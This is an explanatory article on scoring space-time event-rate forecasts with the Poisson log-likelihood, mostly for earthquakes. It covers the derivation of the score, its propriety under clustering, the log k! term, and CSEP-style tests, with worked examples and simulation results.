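# Scoring forecasts of where and when events will occur with the Poisson log-likelihood

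## What is an event-rate forecast, and how is its score computed?

An event-rate forecast gives the expected number of events per unit of area and time, at every place and time in a region. Seismologists make such forecasts for earthquakes, criminologists for crimes and epidemiologists for infections. The forecast is a density that varies over space and time, rather than a list of where and when events will happen. It has to be judged afterwards against the individual points where events occurred.

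The Poisson log-likelihood, or Poisson score, is a standard way to score an event-rate forecast, and a higher score is better. The scorer adds up the logarithm of the forecast rate at each event that occurred, then subtracts the total number of events forecast.

### Rates, expected counts and the Poisson process

For scoring, an event is a point with a place *s* and a time *t*. For an earthquake, these are the epicentre and the moment it began. Magnitude can serve as another coordinate, but place and time are enough to explain the score.

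The rate, λ(*s*,*t*), is the expected number of events per unit of area and time at place *s* and time *t*. Statisticians also call it the intensity. It is not a probability, and it can exceed 1 because its value depends on the units. For example, 2 events per square kilometre per week is the same rate as about 0.29 per square kilometre per day.

Adding up the rate over a region and period *B* gives the expected count there:

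$$\Lambda(B) = \int_B \lambda(s,t)\, ds\, dt$$

Where the rate is constant, the integral is the rate times the area times the duration. A rate of 0.5 events per square kilometre per week, over 3 square kilometres and 4 weeks, gives an expected count of 6. Λ written without a region means the expected count over the full area and period being observed.

A rate alone doesn't settle how probable a given pattern of points is. Six expected events might mean about six scattered ones every time, or nothing at all in most months and a burst of sixty in one month out of ten. To get from rates to probabilities one needs a model of how events scatter around their expected count, and the simplest is the inhomogeneous Poisson process ("inhomogeneous" because the rate may vary from place to place and over time). It rests on two assumptions:

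- The number of events in any region and period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected count there. If that mean is μ, the probability of exactly *k* events is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$.
- Counts in regions that do not overlap are independent. An event here makes an event next door neither more nor less likely.

Real earthquakes plainly break the independence assumption, because they set off aftershocks. The score survives this better than one might expect.

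### Deriving the score

*Clustering leakage into estimated survey selection functions* (2026), an astronomy paper that treats galaxies as the points, has a derivation that needs nothing beyond these two assumptions. Cut the region and period into a large number of tiny cells. Write *x* for place and time together, and let cell *j* have volume Δ*V*ⱼ (its area times its duration). If the cell is small enough, the rate hardly varies inside it, and its expected count is

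$$\mu_j = \lambda(x_j)\,\Delta V_j$$

The Poisson distribution then gives a probability of $e^{-\mu_j}$ that the cell is empty and $\mu_j e^{-\mu_j}$ that it holds one event. The probability of two or more is roughly $\mu_j^2/2$, which is negligible. Suppose a forecast of 4 events is spread evenly over 4,000 cells, so the expected number in each cell is 0.001. The chance that a given cell holds two or more events is about one in two million, and these chances add up to about 0.002 over all the cells. With 40,000 cells, the total falls to about 0.0002. If the cells are small enough, we therefore need to consider only cells that are empty or hold one event.

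Because the cells are independent, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of the cell probabilities. Every cell, empty or not, supplies a factor $e^{-\mu_j}$, and each of the *N* occupied cells supplies an extra factor μ:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\right) \exp\left(-\sum_{\text{all } j} \mu_j\right)$$

The sum in the exponent is the total expected count Λ, and it stays the same however finely one cuts. Taking logs, and writing each μ as a rate times a volume, gives

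$$\log P = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \lambda(x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \Delta V_i - \Lambda$$

The middle sum heads for minus infinity as the cells shrink, since the chance of an event landing in one exact speck of space and time is vanishingly small. But it contains nothing from the forecast. Two forecasters facing the same events have the same middle sum, so it cancels from any comparison between them, and dropping it turns the probability into a probability density. What remains is the Poisson score:

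$$S(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \lambda(s_i,t_i) - \int \lambda(s,t)\, ds\, dt$$

Dropping the cell volumes makes the score depend on the units of the rate. Changing the time unit from weeks to days divides every rate by 7 and lowers every forecast's score by *N* log 7. Differences between forecasts' scores do not change, but a single score means little without another to compare it with.

When the scorer counts events in cells of ordinary size, the Poisson formula also includes a log *k*! term for each cell, which likewise does not depend on the forecast. Some authors reverse the sign of the score and treat it as a penalty, so lower is better.

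*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) proves that the Poisson score is strictly proper for the rate, whether or not the events follow a Poisson process.

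### The event term and the mass term

The sum of logs is the event term. It increases when the forecast assigns higher rates to the places and times where events occurred. Because of the logarithm, the effect of changing a rate depends on the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Doubling the rate at an event adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the term, and halving it subtracts the same amount, whether the original rate was 0.001 or 10. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

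The integral, called the mass term, subtracts one nat from the score for each expected event, wherever the forecaster places it and whether or not an event occurs there. Without this term, a forecaster could improve the score without limit by raising the rate everywhere.

Suppose the forecaster expected μ events in a small patch and *k* occurred. Scaling up the rate there slightly, so that the expected count rises by δ, raises the score by about δ*k*/μ through one term and lowers it by δ through the other. The score therefore rises overall if *k* is larger than μ and falls if it is smaller.

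Brehmer and colleagues' study of forecasts for Italy illustrates this tension. They scored four models' forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above between April 2005 and May 2020, on a grid of 8,993 cells, with a new seven-day forecast every day. The FMC model scored best on days without earthquakes because it always forecast the fewest earthquakes. Over the whole period, however, the LM model had the best average score, a penalty of 2.68 against 2.76 for FMC (lower is better). Its advantage came mostly from central Italy, one of the areas where earthquake sequences occurred during those years.

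A forecaster can also get the pattern right and the overall level wrong. Multiply a whole forecast by a constant *c*. Each of the *N* events gains log *c*, and the mass term grows from Λ to *c*Λ, so

$$S(c\lambda) - S(\lambda) = N \log c - (c-1)\Lambda$$

The slope of this in *c* is *N*/*c* − Λ, where *N* is the number of observed events. The slope is zero at *c* = *N*/Λ, so the best factor makes the forecast total equal the observed total. In *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, Zhuang and Sornette (2026) write the score for a constant rate λ₀ over a duration *T* as *N* log λ₀ − λ₀*T*. The best constant rate is the average, *N*/*T*.

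Overestimating the total number of events by a factor of two lowers the score more than underestimating it by the same factor. If 10 events occur, a forecast total of 20 scores 3.07 nats lower than the same forecast scaled to 10, while a total of 5 scores only 1.93 nats lower. The best scaling factor can be computed only after the number of events, *N*, is known. After a week with no events, it would be zero, which would be a poor choice for the following week.

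The same algebra separates a forecast's shape from its size. Dividing each rate by Λ gives

$$S(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\lambda(x_i)}{\Lambda} + \left(N \log \Lambda - \Lambda\right)$$

The sum depends only on how the forecaster distributed the expected events over space and time, and the bracket depends only on their total number. Brehmer and colleagues use this split to build a family of scores that combine one score for the distribution with another for the total, using an adjustable weight. The Poisson score is the member with a weight of one.

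### A worked example

Suppose two forecasters predict events over one week in four cells of 1 square kilometre each. Each cell's expected count therefore equals its rate per square kilometre per week. Forecaster A expects most of the events in cell 1. Forecaster B has no opinion about where they will occur and assigns the same rate to every cell.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
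| Forecast A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Forecast B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Events observed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For A, the three events in cell 1 bring in ln 2 each and the event in cell 2 brings in ln 1, which is zero. The mass term is 4. So A scores 3 ln 2 − 4 = −1.92. For B every log is zero, and the score is −4. (B's event term vanishes only because the unit of time is the week. In days both scores would drop by 4 ln 7 and the gap would be the same.)

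Both forecasters expected four events and four occurred, so the gap of 2.08 nats comes entirely from how they distributed the expected events among the cells. A's rate was twice B's in cell 1, where three events fell. A's low rates in cells 3 and 4 did not raise its score directly, but they let A put one more expected event in cell 1 while keeping the total at four.

Doubling A to (4, 2, 1, 1) raises the event term by 4 ln 2 = 2.77 and the mass term by 4, so the score falls to −3.15. Halving A also lowers the score, but only to −2.69. *N* and Λ are both 4 for A, so by the scaling result the best factor is 1.

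With its rates doubled, A forecasts twice as many events as occurred but still beats B, whose total was exactly right. A good map can make up for a fair amount of overestimation, but there is a limit, and A with its rates tripled scores −5.53 and loses to B. A forecaster who knew the counts beforehand and reported (3, 1, 0, 0) would have scored 3 ln 3 − 4 = −0.70, the highest possible score that week for a forecast with a constant rate inside each cell.

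### Forecasts that change as events arrive

A's and B's rates were set before the week began and stayed the same throughout. Many earthquake forecasts also fix their rates in advance, but for longer periods. Bray and Schoenberg (2013), in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, describe a typical one, in which the modellers put a smooth hump of rate around each past epicentre, add up the humps, and integrate the sum over each grid cell.

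Other forecasts move with the events. After a large earthquake the rate nearby jumps, then decays over the following days and months. The mathematical object here is the conditional intensity, the rate at place *s* and time *t* given everything that happened before *t*. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, defines it as a limit: take the expected number of events in a tiny area during a tiny interval just after *t*, given the history up to *t*, and divide by the area and the length of the interval. In a self-exciting model it has the form

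$$\lambda(s,t \mid \text{history}) = \nu(s) + \sum_{i:\, t_i < t} g(s - s_i,\, t - t_i)$$

where ν is a steady background rate and *g* is the extra rate that each past event contributes at a given distance and delay. The best-known earthquake version is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, in which larger earthquakes contribute more and aftershocks have aftershocks of their own.

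The score for such a forecast is the same formula, with the conditional intensity in place of λ. The derivation multiplied the cell probabilities by assuming independence, which does not hold for aftershocks. We can still multiply them if we take the cells in order of time and make each probability conditional on what has already happened, because a product of these conditional probabilities is always a valid joint probability. Each factor has the same form as before.

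*Non-stationary spatio-temporal point process modeling for high-resolution COVID-19 data* (2021) and Reinhart's review derive the formula from waiting times. The probability density of the next event is the rate at that moment times the probability that nothing has happened since the last event, which is the exponential of minus the rate accumulated over that interval. Multiplying these exponentials together gives a single exponential covering the whole period, and its logarithm is the mass term. The formula is therefore the exact log-likelihood for a model like ETAS, and it doesn't require assuming that the pattern as a whole is Poisson.

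Each event is scored using the rate just before it occurs, which is why the sum above includes only earlier events. It is easy to get this wrong in code by adding the event to the history before looking up the rate. The event then raises the rate at its own time and place, which makes the score far too high.

The Italian forecasts fall between the two types. Each stayed fixed for its seven days, but the next day's forecast could take account of whatever had happened in the meantime. An earthquake on a Monday evening would not change the forecast issued that morning, even if many aftershocks followed by Sunday.

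A continuously updated forecast can also be scored separately on timing and location. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for models in which a neural network produces the rate, writes the conditional intensity as an overall rate in time multiplied by a probability density over places. The log of a product is a sum, so the score splits into a temporal part, which includes the whole mass term, and a spatial part, which is the sum of the log densities at the epicentres. The benchmark compares models by their log-likelihood on events held back from training.

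### How earthquake testing came to use the score

Modellers had long fitted their models by choosing the parameters that maximize this log-likelihood on past data. Judging a forecast uses the same arithmetic on events that happened after the forecaster had committed to the numbers. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, a paper for a 1995 colloquium, Jackson required a testable hypothesis to specify in advance either its rate per unit of time, area and magnitude or its probabilities for stated intervals.

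That same year, Kagan and Jackson (1995) carried out a test of this kind in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*. They tested Nishenko's forecast, which gave the probability that each of about 100 zones along plate boundaries would have its "characteristic" earthquake within 5, 10 or 20 years from the start of 1989. After five years, they calculated the number of zones filled, the likelihood of the list of filled zones under Nishenko's probabilities, and the ratio of that likelihood to the one under a Poisson model built from smoothed past seismicity. On a strict reading, the forecast predicted 9.2 qualifying earthquakes in those five years, and two occurred. Their likelihood treated each zone as either filled or not, so it is a precursor of the Poisson score, which uses counts.

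The move to scoring counts came with the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) project, which the Southern California Earthquake Center and the United States Geological Survey started in the early 2000s. Several groups had competing models for California, and none was accepted as the null hypothesis that the others had to beat. *Earthquake likelihood model testing* (Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2007) required every modeller to supply average earthquake rates for the same bins of location, magnitude and time, and treated the count in each bin as an independent Poisson variable.

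Three later tests were similar to Kagan and Jackson's. The N-test uses the total number of events, the L-test uses the log-likelihood, and the R-test uses the difference in log-likelihood between two models. Forecasts had to be submitted before 1 January 2006, and the test period lasted five years.

RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began work in California in 2007. By the end of its first decade, CSEP had testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe and was testing more than four hundred models and versions of models. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) review that decade in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. They insist on testing against future data because, when the test data are from the past, modellers may already have built features of them into the model, intentionally or not.

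*Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (2024) describes CSEP's original method as a sum of Poisson log-likelihoods over grid cells, and pyCSEP, the project's software, still offers it. According to *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025), pyCSEP now runs the number and likelihood tests with either a Poisson distribution or a negative binomial, which allows for the extra spread in counts that clustering produces. Zhuang and Sornette report that the top performers in RELM and CSEP have nearly always been models related to ETAS with a background rate that varies by location.

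Most experience with the score comes from earthquake forecasting, but the same log-likelihood applies to other kinds of events. Reinhart's review covers self-exciting models of crime, where one offence can raise the rate of others nearby, and of infectious disease, where one case leads to the next. In these fields, the region of integration may be a city instead of a stretch of the Earth's crust.

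## Why does the score favour honest rates, even when the events are not Poisson?

The score comes from a Poisson process, but earthquakes, crimes and infections all cluster. Forecasters still can't gain on average by reporting a rate other than the one they believe in, such as one exaggerated near past events, because the average score depends on the events only through their true rate.

### The expected score

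Write λ\*(*x*) for the true rate at *x*, where *x* again stands for place and time together. For a forecast fixed in advance, the mass term is the same whatever happens. The event term is random, and Campbell's theorem gives its average. For any function *f*, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\right] = \int f(x)\,\lambda^*(x)\,dx$$

To see why, we can cut the region into tiny cells again. A cell of volume Δ*V* contributes *f*(*x*) for each event inside it, and it holds λ\*(*x*)Δ*V* events on average, so its average contribution is *f*(*x*)λ\*(*x*)Δ*V*. Adding up these averages over all the cells gives the integral. The counts in different cells don't have to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are linked. For example, two fair dice that always show the same number still have an average total of 7.

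Putting log λ in place of *f* and subtracting the mass term gives the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(\lambda) = \int \left[\lambda^*(x)\log\lambda(x) - \lambda(x)\right]dx$$

The integrand at each point depends on the forecast only at that point, so we can find the best forecast one point at a time. If the true rate at a point is *a* and the forecaster reports *r*, the contribution to the expected score is *a* log *r* − *r*. Its slope in *r* is *a*/*r* − 1, which is positive when *r* is below *a* and negative when *r* is above it, so the only peak is at *r* = *a*. Where the true rate is zero, the contribution is −*r*, and the best report is zero. Any map that differs from the true rate map over more than a negligible set of points therefore has a lower expected score, so the score is strictly proper.

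Nobody knows λ\*, but a forecaster can do the same calculation with the rate they believe in, and they will expect to score best by reporting that rate. If they are unsure of the rate, they should report its average. Someone who thinks a fault is equally likely to produce 2 or 10 events next year should forecast 6, even though they don't expect the count to be near 6.

Other scores also favour honest rates. For a single cell with forecast *x* and observed count *y*, Brehmer and colleagues take any strictly convex function *f* (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere) and form the penalty −*f*(*x*) − *f*′(*x*)(*y* − *x*). Every such penalty is lowest on average when *x* is the true mean. Choosing *f*(*x*) = *x*² gives squared error, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Choosing *f*(*x*) = *x*(log *x* − 1) gives *x* − *y* log *x*, which is the Poisson score with its sign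 reversed. Propriety alone is therefore no reason to prefer the Poisson score to squared error, although the two differ in how heavily they penalise different errors.

### What a wrong forecast loses

Subtracting the expected score of a forecast λ from that of the true rate gives the expected loss:

$$L(\lambda) = \int \left[\lambda^*\log\frac{\lambda^*}{\lambda} - \lambda^* + \lambda\right]dx$$

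This loss is the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true rate to the forecast. The ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions and has only the logarithmic term. The other two terms account for the fact that the true and forecast rates need not add up to 1, or to the same total. The loss is zero when the forecast equals the true rate and positive otherwise.

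If the true expected count in a cell is 1 and the forecast is 2, the loss under the Poisson score is 0.31 nats. If the true expected count is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.02, the loss is 0.0031 nats, a hundred times smaller. Under squared error, the losses are 1 and 0.0001, so the error in the quieter cell counts for ten thousand times less. Brehmer and colleagues used both scores on the Italian earthquake forecasts and chose the Poisson score because it puts more emphasis on small forecast values.

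When the forecast is close to the truth, the loss at each point is roughly (λ − λ\*)²/2λ\*. A forecast that is 10% too high everywhere, in a region where the true expected count is 100, loses about half a nat on average. If the events are Poisson, the score difference in a single test has a standard deviation of about one nat, so an error of that size can easily go unnoticed.

The split of the score into shape and size carries over to the loss. Let Λ\* and Λ be the true and forecast totals, and let *p*\* = λ\*/Λ\* and *p* = λ/Λ be the two maps rescaled to add up to 1. Then

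$$L(\lambda) = \Lambda^*\int p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p}\,dx \;+\; \left(\Lambda^*\log\frac{\Lambda^*}{\Lambda} - \Lambda^* + \Lambda\right)$$

The integral, which is multiplied by the true expected number of events, is the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two maps. The bracket is the loss from getting the total wrong. Neither part can be negative, so an error in one can't offset an error in the other.

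If forecast A's rates in the four-cell example, (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), are the true ones, then forecast B, with a rate of 1 in every cell, has the right total but the wrong shape, and on average it scores 0.69 nats a week lower than A. Doubling A's rates makes only the total wrong and lowers the average score by 1.23 nats. A forecast of 2 in every cell has both errors, and its average score is lower by the sum of the two losses, 1.92 nats. The doubled A scored higher than B in the example week because three events fell in cell 1 instead of the expected two, but B would score higher over many weeks.

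Brehmer and colleagues use this split to prove propriety. They apply Campbell's theorem to the shape and a convex-function penalty to the total, and show that neither part can favour a wrong forecast. Their proof therefore covers every score they build from the split.

### Harte's objection and the reply

CSEP participants debated which likelihood to use for forecasts on a grid, and whether the Poisson assumption was satisfactory. Harte (2015), in *Log-likelihood of earthquake models*, started with the simplest Poisson models and built up to self-exciting ones, giving examples in which the counts in space-time cells are provably not Poisson.

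For example, suppose the number of mainshocks in a cell is Poisson with mean 1, and each mainshock sets off a Poisson number of aftershocks in the same cell, also with mean 1. If we ignore aftershocks of aftershocks, the expected count is 2. The cell is empty only when there is no mainshock, which has probability e⁻¹, or 37%. A Poisson count with mean 2 would be zero only 14% of the time. The variance of the count is 5, compared with 2 for a Poisson count.

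A modeller whose model includes aftershocks, and who reports an expected count of 2, is therefore scored with a likelihood that the model doesn't imply. If the cell is empty, the Poisson formula gives a log-likelihood of −2, when the model's own value is −1. Dependence between cells causes a similar error, because an aftershock sequence can extend from one cell into the next. Harte argued that the model determines the form of the likelihood, and that the space-time region of the forecast determines only where to evaluate it. On that view, an ETAS model should keep its own continuous likelihood even when the test requires numbers on a grid.

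Bray and Schoenberg remarked that it was unclear how much the Poisson assumption affected the test results. Brehmer and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter for comparing expected counts. The modeller who reports *x* for the cell with aftershocks has an expected score of 2 log *x* − *x*, which is highest at *x* = 2. The same would be true for a Poisson count with that mean, because only the mean of the count enters the calculation. Neither the events nor the model behind the forecast has to be Poisson, and dependence between cells doesn't change the expected score.

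I think the reply succeeds, but it defends less than some users of the score may want.

The sum of Poisson terms remains a sound way to rank forecasts of the mean, but for clustered events it does not give the probability of the data under the forecaster's model. Any test that simulates Poisson counts to decide whether a score is too low still relies on the Poisson assumption that Harte attacked. Brehmer and colleagues also warn that strong dependence in space or time distorts significance levels and makes real differences between forecasts harder to detect.

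### Simulations with repelling and clustered events

Brehmer and colleagues checked how well such comparisons work on a limited amount of data. They simulated events on a unit square whose true rate rises with distance from one corner, as 6√(*x*² + *y*²), which comes to about 4.6 events per pattern. Six forecasts competed:

- the true rate
- the same shape with its low point moved slightly away from the corner
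- a linear approximation to the true rate
- the shifted forecast with every rate raised by 28%
- a hump near the middle of the square
- a map that slopes the wrong way along one axis

The events came from four kinds of process. The first was a Poisson process. The second was a determinantal process, in which events repel one another. The third was a log-Gaussian Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate map is itself random, so events bunch where the rate happens to be high. The fourth was a Thomas process, which scatters unobserved parent points and places a Poisson number of events near each, 1.5 on average. The first three have exactly the stated rate, and the Thomas process has it approximately.

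Each comparison used 100 independent patterns, and the researchers repeated it 500 times. The main paper reports results for a variant of the Poisson score that keeps the shape part but replaces the part for the total with a squared penalty, (Λ − *N*)²/10. Its supplement (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for the Poisson score itself. The table shows how often a standard significance test at the 5% level preferred the true rate to each wrong forecast.

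| Process | Shifted | Linear | Shifted, 28% too high | Central hump | Wrong slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 46% | 84% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Repelling | 47% | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Clustered (Cox) | 44% | 79% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Clustered (Thomas) | 24% | 53% | 73% | 86% | 99% |

The test almost never favoured a wrong forecast over the true rate, with a frequency that rounds to 0% for every forecast and process. Repulsion made hardly any difference. Clustering in the Thomas process made the true rate much harder to pick out, although the expected losses were nearly the same as for Poisson events.

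Clustered events carry less independent information than the same number of Poisson events. In a Thomas process, the offspring of one parent land close together, where the ratio of the two forecasts is almost the same, so they all shift the score difference in the same direction. With 1.5 offspring per parent on average, this can make the variance of the score difference up to 2.5 times as large as for Poisson events. At that upper limit, a hundred Thomas patterns give about as much information as forty Poisson patterns.

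The squared-penalty score gave nearly the same percentages, partly because of the numbers chosen. For small errors in the total, the Poisson score's average penalty is about (Λ − Λ\*)²/2Λ\*. The true expected number of events is 4.6, so this is about 0.11 times the squared error, close to the factor of 0.1 used in the squared penalty.

An earlier version of the study, *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2021), had a less even balance. It used 20 patterns per comparison and a true rate five times as high, with the same weight of 0.1. The expected total was about 23, and the squared penalty counted against a forecast with 15% too many events about five times as heavily as the Poisson score did. On Poisson events, the squared-penalty score significantly favoured the linear forecast over this inflated one in 29% of repetitions, and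 never the reverse. The Poisson score favoured the inflated forecast in 12% and the linear one in 1%. Both scores are strictly proper, so both rank the true rate best, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. In practice every forecast is wrong to some degree, so the choice between proper scores can determine which forecast ranks first.

### What the score misses in a fixed forecast

The expected score of a forecast fixed in advance depends only on the true rate, so it is the same under any two processes that share that rate, however differently their events cluster. In the region with about six scattered events every month, a constant forecast of six a month scores 6 ln 6 − 6 = 4.75 nats a month on average. In the region with a burst of sixty events in one month out of ten, the same forecast scores −6 in each quiet month and 101.5 in the month of the burst, which also averages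 4.75.

Two modellers who report the same rates therefore get the same score, even if one expects steady activity and the other expects bursts. The difference would matter a great deal to an emergency planner, but the Poisson score of a fixed forecast can't show which modeller was right.

If the forecaster may revise the rate after every event, however, the score is strictly proper for the whole process. Given the history so far, the expected contribution to the score at the next moment has the same form as before, with the true and forecast conditional intensities in place of the two rates. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true conditional intensity at every moment and after every possible history. Brehmer and colleagues point out in their 2021 version that these conditional intensities together determine the distribution of the whole process, including its clustering.

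In the region with bursts, a forecaster who recognised a burst at its first event could raise the rate from 6 to 60 a month. Each of the other 59 events would then score ln 10, or 2.3 nats, more, for a total of 136 nats, while the mass term would grow by at most 54. A forecaster who believed in steady activity would leave the rate at 6 and miss this gain.

Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated self-exciting processes in time, running each simulation 500 times over 50 units of time. The five forecasts shared the correct background rate of 2 and differed only in how much and for how long each event raised the rate. The true forecast usually scored better than the others, so a single run was often enough to identify the right form of clustering.

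When forecasts are updated on a schedule, as the Italian ones are, a modeller can improve the score by raising the rates once a sequence has begun. Within any one week, the only part of a model that affects its score is its expected counts, so two models with the same expected counts get the same score even if they imply different chances of a burst.

### Scores that detect clustering

To have the clustering in a fixed forecast evaluated, the forecaster has to supply more than a rate. One option is the pair rate, which describes how often events occur at two given places together. Brehmer and colleagues built a proper score for this in the supplement and tried it on five forecasts with the same ordinary rate, which the Poisson score could not have told apart. With 30 patterns per comparison, the true pair rate scored significantly better than one without interaction in 63% of repetitions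 when the events clustered, and in 96% when they repelled one another. The method needs a formula for the pair rate, which many models lack.

In *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules*, Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2021) require only that the forecaster can simulate from the model. The scorer draws many patterns from the model and computes a summary of each, and of the observed pattern. The penalty is the average distance between the observed summary and the simulated ones, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated summaries. Without the subtraction, a forecaster would do best by simulating patterns that were all alike.

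The summary determines what the score can detect. One version uses a smoothed map of the events and mainly measures the rate. Another uses Ripley's K-function, which roughly counts the pairs of events closer together than a given distance, after allowing for the rate. Clustered events have more close pairs than Poisson events, and events that repel each other have fewer.

Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues compared the two versions on five models: three Poisson processes, one process with repulsion and one with clusters. They used each model in turn as the truth and as a forecast, with 100 observed patterns per combination and 100 simulated patterns for each score. Both versions gave the true model the best average score every time. The map version could not reliably separate a uniform Poisson process from a repelling process with almost the same rate (the *p*-values were 8% and 15%, depending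 on which was true). The K-function version separated every pair of models that differed in clustering or repulsion, but the score differences between Poisson processes with different rates were not significant. A user who cares about both the rate and the clustering or repulsion would need both scores.

They also applied the K-function version to the positions of Pacific silver firs on eight plots in Washington State, fitting five cluster models to half of the plots and testing them on the other half. All five models had a constant rate, so the Poisson score could have distinguished them only by their expected number of trees. The Cauchy cluster process had a significantly better K-function score than the other four models for the 1978 and 1990 surveys.

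These scores take longer to compute and are noisier. In another experiment, Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues used 300 simulated patterns per forecast, and computing 9,000 scores took about 15 minutes on one laptop core, or about a tenth of a second each, for simple Poisson models with about a hundred events. Using fewer simulated patterns saves time but adds random error to the score. When the researchers compared Poisson models that differed only in their rates, the log-likelihood was almost always the best at identifying the true one. They recommend it whenever one can calculate the density of every competing model.

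## What does the log k! term do, and when can it be left out?

For a grid cell with expected count *m* and observed count *k*, the logarithm of the Poisson probability is

$$\log P(k) = k\log m - m - \log k!$$

The first two terms are the cell's contribution to the Poisson score. The third doesn't appear in the score because the derivation used cells so small that none held more than one event, and log 0! and log 1! are both zero. A cell of ordinary size can hold several events, in which case log k! is positive.

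The factorial *k*! is the number of orders in which the same *k* events can be listed. Suppose we cut a cell into *M* tiny pieces and place three events in it. Each event can go into any of the *M* pieces, which makes about *M*³ lists. But the events have no labels, so listing pieces 5, 9 and 20 describes the same pattern as listing 20, 5 and 9. Each pattern appears in 3! = 6 lists, so there are about *M*³/6 patterns. Each pattern has a probability of about (*m*/*M*)³e⁻ᵐ, and these probabilities add up to *m*³e⁻ᵐ/6, the Poisson formula for three events.

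### Comparing forecasts on the same cells

The log *k*! term contains *k* but not *m*, so it is the same for every forecast of the same cells. In the four-cell example, three events fell in cell 1, and log 3! is 1.79. Including the term lowers forecast A's score from −1.92 to −3.71 and forecast B's from −4 to −5.79, so the gap between them stays at 2.08.

The log k! term doesn't affect propriety either. Its average depends only on how the true counts vary, which the forecaster can't change, so the same forecast has the best expected score with or without it. Brehmer and colleagues leave it out for this reason. In *pyCSEP*, Savran, Bayona and colleagues (2022) give a formula with no factorial for comparing two gridded earthquake forecasts.

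### When the term has to stay

With the term included, A's score of −3.71 means that A gave a probability of 2.4% to the exact counts that occurred. B gave them 0.3%. Without the term, the exponential of A's score is 14.7%, which is six times too high.

Without the log k! term, the log-likelihood can be positive, which would correspond to a probability above 1. A user of gamma-ray astronomy software reported its log-likelihood values as a possible bug. In CTA Redmine's *Support #2658*, Jürgen Knödlseder replied that the software omits the factorial because it is constant and would only take computing time, so the result can be positive or negative.

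The log k! term also matters when a Poisson forecast is compared with a forecast that uses a different count distribution. In the earlier example of a cell where mainshocks set off aftershocks and the expected count is 2, the clustered model gave five events a probability of 5.4%, and a Poisson forecast with the same mean gave 3.6%. If five events occur, the clustered model should score 0.40 nats higher. If the scorer drops log 5! from only the Poisson formula, the Poisson forecast wrongly scores 4.39 nats higher.

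The same mistake would be much larger with real data. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) fits two distributions to the number of Italian earthquakes in each of twenty five-year periods. The mean was 8.55 and the variance 23.73, although a Poisson distribution would make them equal. The alternative was the negative binomial:

$$P(n) = \frac{\Gamma(\tau+n)}{\Gamma(\tau)\,n!}\,\nu^{\tau}(1-\nu)^n$$

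The negative binomial distribution has two parameters, τ and ν, which allow the variance to exceed the mean. The Akaike information criterion is minus twice the log-likelihood plus two for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. The negative binomial scored 117.32 and the Poisson 126.20.

Based on these figures, the factorials lower the Poisson log-likelihood by about 258 nats. Without them, the Poisson criterion would be about −390, and the Poisson would appear much better even though it is the worse distribution. One could safely drop *n*! from both formulas because it cancels in the comparison, but Γ(τ+*n*)/Γ(τ) would have to stay because it depends on the fitted τ.

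A Poisson forecast is often compared with a forecast whose score has no log k! term to cancel its own. Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better*, simulated about five million catalogues from an ETAS model for each test period. One version of the forecast used the smoothed distribution of simulated counts in each cell, and was scored by the log of the probability it gave to the observed count. The other kept only the mean count in each cell, assumed a Poisson distribution, and was scored by the Poisson formula with its factorial. On synthetic data, the full distribution scored better in nearly all of the 20 test periods. This result depends on keeping the factorial, since dropping it would have raised only the Poisson version's score.

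The term also differs between data sets. Under B, the expected count is one event in each of four cells. Without the term, B scores −4 whether each cell gets one event or all four events land in one particular cell. With the term, the first outcome still scores −4, but the second scores −7.18 because it is 24 times less likely under B.

### The L-test

So far the comparisons have been between forecasts. The L-test, which *Earthquake likelihood model testing* introduced for RELM, checks a single forecast against the data. If the forecast is right, its log-likelihood should be about as high as it would be for catalogues drawn from the forecast itself. The tester proceeds as follows:

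1. Compute the log-likelihood of the observed counts.
2. Draw a count for every cell from a Poisson distribution with the forecast mean, and compute the log-likelihood of this simulated catalogue.
3. Repeat the second step many times, and find γ, the fraction of simulated values that are no higher than the observed one.

A very small γ means the observed pattern was less likely than nearly every pattern the forecast would produce. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) rejects a model when γ is below 0.025. The original RELM test rejected only low values, on the view that a forecast shouldn't fail for scoring too well. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) also rejects values above 0.975.

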